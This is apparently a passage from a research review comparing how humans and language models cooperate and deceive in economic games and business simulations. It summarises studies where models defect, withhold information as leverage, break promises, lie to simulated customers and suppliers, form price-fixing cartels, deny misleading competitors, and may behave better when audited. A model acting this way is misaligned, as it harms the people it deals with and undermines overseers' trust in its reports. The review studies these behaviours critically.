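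Another line of research varies how much people think before they choose, without changing their abilities. In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), Rand, Greene and Nowak reported that people who had to decide quickly gave more to a common pool than people who had to wait. If that is right, reasoning may undermine cooperation by helping people notice when they can get away with selfishness.

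*Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* (Mosleh and Rand, 2018) explains the effect with the theory that cooperation becomes a habit because it usually benefits people in daily life, and that deliberation lets them override the habit when it doesn't. In the paper's simulations, agents play a mixture of one-off and endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They can act on habit or give up some payoff to find out which game they are in.

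Suppose that four games in five are repeated, that c = 1, and that everyone cooperates by habit. An agent that discovers it is in a game that isn't repeated can defect safely and gain 1, so knowing which kind of game it is in is worth 0.2 on average. The effort of deliberating varies at random between 0 and 1, and the agent deliberates only when the effort is below 0.2, which is about a fifth of the time. These agents prevail when repeated games are common enough, but habitual defectors who never deliberate prevail when repeated games are rare. When agents have fewer neighbours, habitual cooperation survives with fewer repeated games, and agents deliberate less.

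The simulation results depend on assumptions about how the effort of deliberating varies. Mosleh and Rand acknowledge that other assumptions can favour agents who defect by habit and deliberate to recognise when cooperation will benefit them. The theory doesn't imply that thinking always makes people selfish. According to their summary of an earlier meta-analysis, deliberation reduced cooperation where defecting was clearly the better choice but supported it where cooperating could benefit the person doing it.

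The experimental evidence is disputed. In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated the time-pressure experiment and found almost no difference in cooperation between hurried and delayed participants when they counted everyone. Mosleh and Rand reply that 66% of the hurried participants did not answer in time, and they cite a later preregistered study that fixed this problem and again found more cooperation under time pressure. Excluding the slow participants would not have been enough, because people who answer quickly may differ from those who don't.

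Kvarven and colleagues (2020), in *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited*, pooled 82 experiments with more than 29,000 participants. They found more cooperation when people relied on intuition, but detected no effect after excluding six experiments that encouraged participants to follow their emotions. This pooled result is stronger evidence than any single replication, and it leaves little reason to think that a few more seconds of thought make people noticeably more selfish.

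None of these cooperation experiments measures deception, but *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis et al., 2019) pooled studies that do. Encouraging people to rely on intuition made them more likely to lie when the lie harmed no specific person, for example when the money came from an experimenter's budget, but had no significant effect when it did harm a specific person. So people are not generally honest by instinct and dishonest once they reflect.

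### What decides whether the ability is used

Most of these findings would make sense if cognitive capacity gave animals and people the ability to deceive, while repeated interaction and observation determined whether they used it. Cleaner fish treat clients better when other fish are watching, and more intelligent people cooperate more when another round is likely.

The soldiers fit less well, because those with higher scores lied less even though no individual's lie could be proved and the reward did not depend on future dealings. Something besides fear of detection must have kept many of them honest, and it did not weaken with intelligence. People learn norms of honesty from families, schools and colleagues, and those who do well on tests may have had more practice at following these norms or been rewarded more for it. If so, the correlation comes from how a society treats its capable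 members, and it need not hold for capable agents with a different history.

Proto and colleagues made every defection visible, while Ruffle and Tobol made it impossible to prove any individual lie, so cleverer people in these experiments could not reduce their chance of being caught. The merchant who learns when the café owner weighs her bags can reduce that chance. A proper test would let people of differing ability hide their cheating from partners who could look for it and refuse to deal with them again. The primate records come closest to this situation, but they include only the tricks that a human observer detected.

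## Do more capable language models cooperate less?

A few more seconds of thought make little difference to how generous people are, but reasoning greatly changed how some language models behaved. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers directly, with o1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers.

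In Li and Shirado's public goods game, each of four players could contribute 100 points to a pool, which was doubled and split equally among them. A player who contributed got only 50 points back, but the group gained 100. Over 100 trials, GPT-4o contributed 96 times and o1 20 times. Li and Shirado also tested pairs of models from three other developers, and had all eight models play a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which a player could give 100 points and the partner would receive 200.

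| Model without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation in 100 trials | Public goods game, cooperation in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek: V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every pair, though some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The developer mattered at least as much as reasoning did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking cooperated far more often than DeepSeek-V3 did without reasoning.

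The two models in a pair may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also varied how much GPT-4o reasoned. When it had to write out five or six steps before choosing, its contributions fell by about 60%. With fifteen steps, it contributed a third of the time. Telling it to reflect on its first answer and choose again had a similar effect.

Li and Shirado then had groups of four play for ten rounds. Groups with only GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, while those with only o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed. But GPT-4o gradually contributed less, and each additional o1 player lowered the group's earnings. As expected in a social dilemma, reasoning helped a player earn more than its partners but left the group with less.

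Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar gap when players could reward and punish one another. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens, joined either a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that didn't, and decided how much to contribute. Four models without special training in reasoning each contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. The reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview averaged 5.4 and 9.2.

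In the same experiment, however, OpenAI's o3-mini gave more when it reasoned more. It contributed 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run at high effort. The players in that run earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed anything, presumably because they punished one another so often. Each punishment took three tokens from the victim and one from the punisher.

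### Twenty-five models

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, ten of which measured cooperation. The prompts gave the rules, the payoffs, the number of rounds and all the players' previous moves. They labelled the options with neutral letters, so a model could not pick one just because it was called "cooperate".

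Cooperation ranged from 1.5% of moves for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in games of coordination and strategic depth, so differences in how well they understood games don't fully explain the gap in cooperation.

Reasoning hardly mattered in this larger comparison. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40% of the time with or without it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 27% of the time with it and 29% without. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated 37% of the time and V3 31%, whereas Li and Shirado had found R1 less cooperative than V3. Both studies tested the same two models, so the effect of reasoning evidently depends on the game and the prompt too.

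Newer models were not consistently less cooperative either. Among OpenAI's "mini" models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 39% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's "Flash" models, it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 29% for 2.5 and 57% for 3. The companies' larger models did not follow these trends. GPT-4.1 cooperated 54% of the time, GPT-5.3 23% and GPT-5.4 48%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56% of the time and its successor, 3.1 Pro, 36%.

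Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability does. Anthropic's four larger models support this, since they all had cooperation rates between 69% and 71.5%. OpenAI's models, however, ranged from 1.5% to 54%. A calculation from the 25 published rates shows that grouping the models by developer accounts for about 40% of the variance in cooperation. Random groups of the same sizes would account for about 25% on average, so the developer is a weaker predictor than the 40% figure suggests.

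A simpler division, between frontier models and the rest, explains nearly as much of the variance (36%). Affonso's nine frontier models cooperated 55% of the time on average, and the other sixteen, which were mostly cheaper, 30%. These data are enough to reject the idea that more capable models always cooperate less, but they don't establish that capability increases cooperation, because the two groups faced different opponents. The frontier models played only against fixed programs such as tit for tat, while the others also played one another, and some of those almost never cooperated.

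### What models do in the last round

Most of Affonso's cooperation games lasted ten rounds, and the players knew it. In the tenth round, a model had no future cooperation to lose, so its choice gives some indication of why it had cooperated until then.

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
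| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 30% | 0% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated while its partner could still respond and never did so afterwards, like the selfish merchant who fills every bag until the café owner's last week. Its written reasoning changed at the same point, from trust and reputation to defecting. We cannot tell from these figures whether it had planned to defect from the start or noticed only in the tenth round that its partner could no longer respond. In the ninth round, it cooperated about as often as Claude Opus 4.6, so someone who saw only the first nine rounds would not have expected the two models to differ so much in the tenth.

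Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated as often in the last round as in the one before. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that it may not have applied backward induction. Another possible explanation is simpler. Opus 4.6 played close to tit for tat, cooperating 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. A tit-for-tat player ignores the round number, so it defects in the last round only if its opponent has just defected. That would also explain why its cooperation rate was 57% rather than close to 100%, since many of the fixed opponents defected regularly.

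If Opus 4.6 cooperates because it values cooperation, a more capable successor with greater foresight might still cooperate. If it overlooked the significance of the last round, a successor that noticed might defect. A better test would be to ask the model what a purely selfish player should do in the tenth round, then see whether it cooperates anyway.

### When helping costs nothing

A model that keeps its points in a public goods game may only be following its own interest. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that motive by letting agents help each other without losing anything. Ten agents, all copies of the same model, worked on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. An agent that sent a piece also kept it. Each agent's revenue depended only on the tasks it handed in, but the researchers told every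 agent to maximise the group's revenue and to cooperate.

The best policy was easy to work out. Each agent should ask for what it needs, send whatever others ask for and hand in each task as soon as it is finished. A simple program that did this completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of that total, while the less capable o3-mini reached 50%.

An agent could do badly because it withheld information or because it was bad at the job. Yadav and colleagues separated these causes by automating one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software asked for every missing piece of information, and the agents only had to send the pieces and hand in their tasks, so a low score suggests they withheld information. In the other version, software answered every request truthfully, so a low score meant the agents had failed to ask for what they needed or to finish their tasks.

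| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

(Scores are percentages of what the simple program achieved.)

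When its requests were always answered, o3 did almost perfectly, so it understood the task. But when the result depended only on its willingness to send information, it did no better than in the normal game. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, sent what others asked for but was poor at getting what it needed.

The private notes agents wrote before acting fit this account of o3. Yadav and colleagues found plans to withhold information or use it as leverage in 39% of o3's notes, and in none of Claude Sonnet 4's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although bargaining could only slow the group down.

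The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. In the normal game, it answered 95% of requests, which suggests it was willing to help. Its score fell sharply only when software made the requests. It may have handled the larger number of requests badly, in which case the test counts some incompetence as unwillingness.

Yadav and colleagues found no correlation (r = 0.16) between these scores in the normal game and the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. But with only eight models, the data would fit anything from a fairly strong negative correlation to a strong positive one. The contrast between o3 and o3-mini shows that a more capable model can do worse, but not that more capable models generally do.

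Small changes raised output substantially. Paying agents a tenth of a task's value for each piece they sent nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the optimum. Spelling out the best policy in the instructions doubled GPT-5-mini's output. A model that withholds free help but sends it for a small payment may be treating the exercise as a market, where giving something away looks like a mistake. It does not seem determined to harm the group.

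### Models that try to earn as much as they can

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points and tested which arrangements would make them cooperate. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game in which one player can invest and the other can share the returns, and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other.

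In the unmodified games, all the recent models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned at length. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games. Tewolde and colleagues then tried four arrangements.

- With repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 80% after each round and saw what had happened in the last three rounds.
- With reputation, players changed partners every round and saw the new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.
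- With a mediator, players could hand their decision to a third party that followed a published plan.
- With a contract, players agreed on payments that depended on what each of them did.

For mediators and contracts, the models proposed the terms themselves and voted on them. In the giving game with b = 3 and c = 1, a good mediator would cooperate for both players if both used it, but defect on behalf of a player who used it alone. A player who used it would earn 2 if the partner also used it, and would never earn less than by choosing a move independently. A good contract might require a lone defector to pay the cooperator 2. Cooperating would then be better whatever the partner did, because it would earn 2 instead of 3 − 2 = 1 against a cooperator, and −1 + 2 = 1 instead of 0 against a defector.

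The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, from 0% if everyone defected to 100% if everyone cooperated.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After selection for higher payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | not tested |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | not tested |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
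| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The last column comes from a simulation of users who gradually switch to whichever models earn higher payoffs. Without any arrangement, the simulation eliminated the more cooperative models. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it favoured models that cooperated when doing so raised their payoffs, and eliminated those that played badly, such as GPT-4o. Tewolde and colleagues could not include reputation because players in those games changed partners every round, and the simulation required a payoff for each fixed combination of models.

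This is the best evidence in the section that capable models with selfish goals can cooperate. They mostly cited their own payoffs as reasons, so they didn't need to be kind to cooperate. But the simulation could select only among six existing models, so it could not produce a new kind of player that had learned to exploit the survivors, as newcomers do in the evolutionary models. Players also saw what their partners had done, and nobody could break a contract, so the chance of detection was close to 1. We can therefore infer little from the results about a selfish model that can cheat unseen.

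Reputation worked poorly, even though in theory it can support full cooperation. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. They defected at least 80% of the time against partners who had just defected. If they did this without considering whom the partner had defected against, they would have punished justified refusals along with selfish ones, which is the error that undermines image scoring. The fuller record should have helped them tell the two apart, but they cooperated less when they had it.

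### When a longer record makes matters worse

Liu and colleagues varied how many past rounds models could see and found that more information also reduced cooperation. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, and some declines were steep. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 21% when it could see eighty.

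The prompts' extra length alone could have confused the models. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept the prompt at eighty rounds and replaced all except the last two with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested this way. The models were evidently reacting to old defections, which stayed in the prompt long after they might have been forgiven.

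Written reasoning often reduced cooperation further. In one game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time when it gave only its decision, but only 7% of the time when it first had to write out its reasoning about the eighty rounds. For this comparison, Liu and colleagues chose the game where reasoning reduced each model's cooperation most, so the typical effect is smaller. Their examples suggest that cooperation fell because the models spent much of the extra text listing past defections.

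More capable models kept cooperating in only some of the games. In the prisoner's dilemma with eighty rounds in view, the larger GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 100% of the time, while the smaller version's cooperation had collapsed. But in the public goods game, the larger model's cooperation rate fell from 75% to 4%. Llama-3.3-70B kept cooperating fully in three of the four games. All these models played against copies of themselves, so the results also reflect how readily two identical players fall into a cycle of retaliation.

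### Instructions, framing and familiar games

A language model gains nothing from the points it earns, so its goal has to come from the prompt or its training. The goals given to the models differed considerably between experiments.

| Study | Most recent models tested | Goal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Shirado | o1, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | o1-preview, o3-mini | None |
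| Yadav and colleagues | o3, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Maximise the group's revenue |
| Affonso | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None described, only rules and payoffs |
| Tewolde and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash | Maximise one's own points |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout | Maximise one's own rewards over the long run |

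The goal a model is given probably has a large effect on whether it cooperates. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 single-round prisoner's dilemmas when Li and Shirado gave it no goal, but only about half the time when Tewolde and colleagues told it to maximise its own points. In both games, cooperating gave the other player twice what the cooperator gave up. But Tewolde and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to reason before choosing, which reduces its cooperation even without a selfish goal. A cooperative goal does not guarantee cooperation either, since o3 withheld information even when told to help the group.

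When the prompt sets no goal, a model has to guess what the exercise is for. A reasoning model may recognise a public goods game from economics textbooks and give the textbook answer, which is to contribute nothing. The explanations that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues collected suggest this, because models whose contributions declined over time cited equilibrium strategies far more often than models that became more cooperative. If so, the 2025 results may partly reflect how strongly reasoning models treat a social dilemma as an exam question, which would make them weaker evidence of how the same models would treat a colleague or a customer.

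As a precaution, Li and Shirado did not name the game in their prompts. They also did not tell the models how many rounds they would play, partly because models may have read that cooperation is beneficial in repeated games. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues repeated the experiment with one cooperative and one uncooperative model, replacing the abstract rules with a story, and both models behaved much as before. But a capable model can recognise a game without its name. Affonso used neutral letters for the options but kept the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that appear in many accounts of the prisoner's dilemma. Affonso also planned tests with cover stories but did not run them on a large scale.

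Familiarity can also make a model look more cooperative. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect the reason is that the game is simple or appears so often in training data. In the less familiar traveller's dilemma, several models undercut their partners in the first round even when they would probably meet again. High cooperation in a famous game may therefore be a poor guide to cooperation in an unfamiliar game with the same incentives.

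The strongest evidence that reasoning reduces cooperation comes from o1, o1-mini and other early reasoning models. Of these studies, only Affonso tested models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each model played each fixed opponent only once per game. Cooperation rose by 25 percentage points between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 and fell by 20 between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, so one model's results don't reliably predict its successor's.

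## Do more capable language models lie more when lying pays?

In most of the games so far, a model could only cooperate or defect. A model that can also send messages can lie about what it will do or what it knows. In these tests, a model counts as lying if it states an intention and then does something else, or if it states as fact something it knows to be false.

A merchant who labels a 950-gram bag "one kilogram" is lying only if he knows the true weight. If his scale is wrong, he has made an error. If his employer ordered the false label, using it shows his obedience more than his own inclination to deceive. Researchers testing language models often struggle to separate these cases. They can't observe what a model intends, so they compare its words with its actions, or with what it said when it had no reason to lie.

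### Misreporting a move

In Matching Pennies, one player wins if both choose the same option, and the other wins if they choose differently. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025), eight models each chose an option in secret and then wrote a message to their opponent, who chose last. Taylor and Bergen counted a message as a lie if it named the option the model had not chosen. They also tested two variations in which lying could not help, one where the opponent had already chosen and one where every outcome was worth zero points. Each model played each version 144 times.

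| Model | Score on a mathematics test | Lies when lying could help | Lies when the opponent had already chosen | Lies with no points at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku | 41% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 28% | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 53% | 23 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus | 61% | 32 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet | 41% | 41 | 13 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 41 | 5 | 4 |
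| Llama 3 70B | 50% | 71 | 25 | 32 |

The five models that lied most often lied significantly less in both variations, so their false messages were not just random errors.

The link with reasoning ability is much weaker. Taylor and Bergen compared each model's mathematics score with how much more it lied when lying could help. Only one of their three comparisons produced a significant correlation (0.81), and that one covers seven models and depends heavily on Claude Opus. Without Opus, the published counts give a correlation of 0.62, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku had almost the same mathematics score, yet Sonnet lied twenty times as often.

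The models didn't always lie strategically, either. In a three-round version, GPT-4 Turbo lied 14 times in the first round and never in the third, and Claude Opus went from 24 lies to one. A strategic liar would have no reason to stop in the last round, since there are no later rounds in which its credibility would matter. Matching Pennies is also zero-sum, so a lie there is like a bluff in poker and doesn't risk a profitable relationship.

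### Breaking a promise

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, used games in which players often stand to gain from one another's honesty. For six games with three to five players, they listed every possible combination of promises. For each combination, they calculated what would happen to one player and to the group if that player broke its promise while everyone else kept theirs. They then told a model what it and the others had promised and asked for its actual move.

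Nine models broke their promises 56.6% of the time on average. Shi and colleagues sorted the broken promises by who would benefit and, for each kind, measured how often models broke a promise when they had the opportunity.

| Kind of lie | Effect on the liar | Effect on the group | Taken when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually beneficial | Gains | No worse off | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Worse off | 38.4% |
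| Altruistic | Does not gain | Better off | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not gain | No better off | 19.3% |

Many of the mutually beneficial lies are harmless. In one game, the group's reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes. If one player has promised an effort of only 1, another who has promised 5 can drop to 1 without hurting anyone.

Other lies are harmless only if the other players are more honest than the liar. In the volunteer's dilemma, a volunteer gets 0 and everyone else gets 1, but if nobody volunteers, each player loses 5. When two players have promised to volunteer, either can back out and gain 1 without hurting the group, as long as the other still volunteers. If both back out, everyone loses 5.

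The study includes models of different sizes from the same families, which allows a comparison across capability. In its public goods game, a player promises to contribute between 0 and 5 tokens but always earns most by contributing nothing. The player therefore gains by breaking five of the six possible promises (83%). GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini broke 83% of their promises, which is every one they could gain by breaking, while the smaller GPT-5-nano broke about 50%. Alibaba's larger Qwen3 model also broke 83%, and its smaller one broke none.

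The smaller Qwen3 model may have kept its promises because it repeated whatever it had supposedly announced, not because it was more honest on principle. It also kept almost all its promises in the lowest-effort game, where breaking them would have harmed nobody. The results may therefore not be clear evidence that larger models lie more when lying pays.

The prompt also assigned each model its promise and told it to maximise its payout. In most cases, the models barely acknowledged a promise in their written reasoning before breaking it. Shi and colleagues interpret this as unreflective pursuit of the highest payoff rather than deliberate deception. The larger models may therefore have been better at finding the most profitable move without being more inclined to mislead anyone, although breaking a promise could still hurt a partner who had relied on it.

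### Threats, diversions and betrayals

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which twenty copies of GPT-5-mini managed industries and armies that used up a shared natural resource. Each turn, the copies wrote their own declarations telling their neighbours whom they would attack next, if anyone.

When the prompt did not mention lying, 44% of declarations differed from what the agent did on the next turn. That share rose to 65% when the prompt permitted lying. Most of the increase came from declarations that named one target before the agent attacked another, which rose from 17% to 34% of the total. Agents also often threatened an attack and did not carry it out. They promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4% to 2% of declarations. Showing agents how truthful their neighbours had been left the overall share of false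 declarations about the same but reduced these betrayals.

The 44% probably overstates how much the agents lied. They declared an intention on one turn and acted on the next, after others had moved, so some may have changed their plans. But the low rate of betrayal is a share of all declarations, including threats. If agents seldom promised peace, they may have broken a much larger share of those promises. Because every agent ran on the same model, the experiment can't show whether more capable models lie more.

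### Lying about a known fact

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) presents KnownLieBench, a test that more carefully separates unprompted lies from mistakes and from lies told on instruction. The model first answers a neutral question, such as whether a customer is entitled to a refund under a written policy. Only cases that it answers correctly count. The model then represents the company in a conversation with a simulated customer. In one version, its private instructions give it a business reason to deny the refund but do not mention lying. In another, they include an order to lie.

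The test covered 18 models, several from the same developers. The table shows how often they lied when they had only the business reason, averaged over customers who began with high, medium or low trust in the agent.

| Developer | Smaller or older model | Larger or newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4-mini: 0% | GPT-5.5: 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5: 1.6% | Claude Opus 4.8: 0.5% |
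| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 12.5% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 37.5% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-27B: 36% | Qwen3.7-Max: 35% |
| DeepSeek | V3.2: 42% | V4-Pro: 53% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B: 48% | Llama 3.3 70B: 29% |

Larger or newer models from Google and DeepSeek lied more than the same developer's smaller or older ones. Meta's lied less, and those from the other three developers lied about as often. The differences between developers were much larger than the differences within them. Of two leading models from 2026, GPT-5.5 never lied and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of its conversations.

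When ordered to lie, 13 of the 18 models did so more than 80% of the time, but GPT-5.5 still never lied and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did. Much weaker models could invent a refund policy, so these two surely could have too. Their low scores therefore reflect how they were disposed to behave in this setting, and they may behave differently in others.

This is the best evidence here against a general rule that more capable models lie more. But it covers only customer service, and each percentage in the table comes from fewer than 200 conversations.

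A broader comparison, *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), evaluates models for use by the Dutch government. Models with higher factual accuracy tended to score slightly higher on honesty. But GPT-5 scored highest on accuracy and lowest on honesty, so one can't infer a model's honesty from its accuracy.

### Does reasoning make models more honest?

Reasoning sharply reduced cooperation in some of the games that Li and Shirado tested. But in *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning made models more honest. They gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant giving something up. In one, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000.

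Models that answered immediately preferred the honest option about 80% of the time, though less often as honesty meant giving up more. They were more likely to choose honesty when they reasoned first, and longer reasoning generally strengthened the effect. This happened in several model families and sizes.

The arguments in the models' reasoning did not seem to make them honest. When another model read that reasoning with the final decision removed, it correctly predicted 97% of the honest choices but only 53% of the dishonest ones, about the same as guessing. Rewording the question or asking the model to answer again also reversed dishonest choices more often than honest ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives a model more opportunities to move away from an unstable dishonest answer.

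However, the models were choosing what someone in a story should do, and they lost nothing by recommending honesty. The dilemmas also presented the choice as moral, whereas a public goods game presents it as a matter of points. That may explain why reasoning had opposite effects in the two kinds of test.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) looks at a case where reasoning models have a strategic skill but do not use it. A model is given a number and advises someone who must act on it, but the model's incentives favor a somewhat higher action than the number justifies. In the standard economic theory of such advice, the adviser's equilibrium strategy is to reveal only which of a few ranges contains the number.

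By default, the eight models tested did not do this, but instead reported the true number plus the amount by which they aimed to raise the action. If the number was 40 and a model's target was 10 higher, it would report 50. The report is false, but a listener who has learned this pattern can subtract 10 to recover the true number.

When the prompt specified how many ranges to use, the reasoning models could work out the right ranges, and the strongest did so in 84% to 99% of its messages. The models without reasoning never did. But being vague made the adviser worse off in 29 of 32 comparisons, because listeners had learned to interpret its usual messages. The experiment shows that reasoning made models better at being strategically vague, but it can't show whether reasoning models would choose to be vague if it benefited them.

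### What competition teaches

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had two models compete for a contract, each with private information about what it could deliver. In one example, the client wanted a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needed 21 days and the other needed $6,500, so neither could honestly offer what the client wanted. After a session, a bidder reviewed the result, rewrote its strategy and competed again, which gave it a chance to learn from losing.

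Even when the instructions said nothing about deception, the six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of their first sessions. After revising their strategies once, they did so in 90% to 98%. The three reasoning models averaged 90% before the revision and 95% after, compared with 87% and 93% for the other three. These differences are too small to establish much about reasoning.

The revised strategies also won more contracts. GPT-5's win rate, for example, rose from 6% to 48%. However, the published figures imply that the two bidders together won only about 8% of the contracts before revision, even though the client was instructed to pick one of them. Until someone explains that discrepancy, the size of the improvement means little.

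Ying and colleagues also guided some agents towards honesty and others towards deception. Both groups could win, but the deceptive strategies worked better in new scenarios. Qwen's deceptive strategy won every contract in nine new scenarios, while its honest one won 67%.

The "honest" agents still made false claims in about 40% of their turns. Two of the three averaged more than five false claims per session, while agents that had revised their strategies without guidance averaged fewer than four. The experiment therefore compares degrees and styles of deception, and can't show whether a truthful strategy would survive.

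It also strongly favors deception, because the client chooses based on what the bidders say and never finds out whether the winner can deliver. Ying and colleagues call deception evolutionarily stable, but a single revision can't show whether it would last, especially if clients could remember who had let them down.

### Competing businesses

Simulated businesses give models more time to build relationships and to abuse them. In Vending-Bench, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending business for a simulated year. Its score is the money it has at the end, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In another version, several models compete at the same location and can email one another.

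In a test from July 2026, three models bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle to resell. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14 to undercut them, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). The agreement was a scheme to overcharge customers, so customers benefited slightly when GPT-5.6 Sol broke it.

Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechFeed's Japanese summary of the same TechCrunch report. Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week. It also falsely told suppliers that their competitors had offered better terms. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182 (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). With only three models, we can't tell whether it earned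 more because it broke agreements or because it was better at running the business.

Lying is not always necessary to win. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, while GPT-5.5 won without such tactics. The article relies on a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had an obvious interest in the comparison, although he was citing Andon Labs' results.

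Anthropic's successive models do not show a steady trend either. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 had largely dropped deceptive negotiation, but that Claude Fable 5 invented a competing quote to pressure a supplier. Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

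Opus 5 then broke 11 agreements, although Anthropic had reported days earlier that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be correct. TechFeed notes that Anthropic used standard auditing environments, whereas the vending competition scores a model only on how much money it makes.

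## Does the prospect of being caught keep language models honest?

Claude Opus 5 may have looked more honest in Anthropic's audits than in the vending competition only because it had less to gain from deception there. But it may also have behaved better because it noticed it was being audited. When a merchant fills every bag in front of the café owner's scale, the owner can't tell whether the merchant is honest or merely afraid of being caught.

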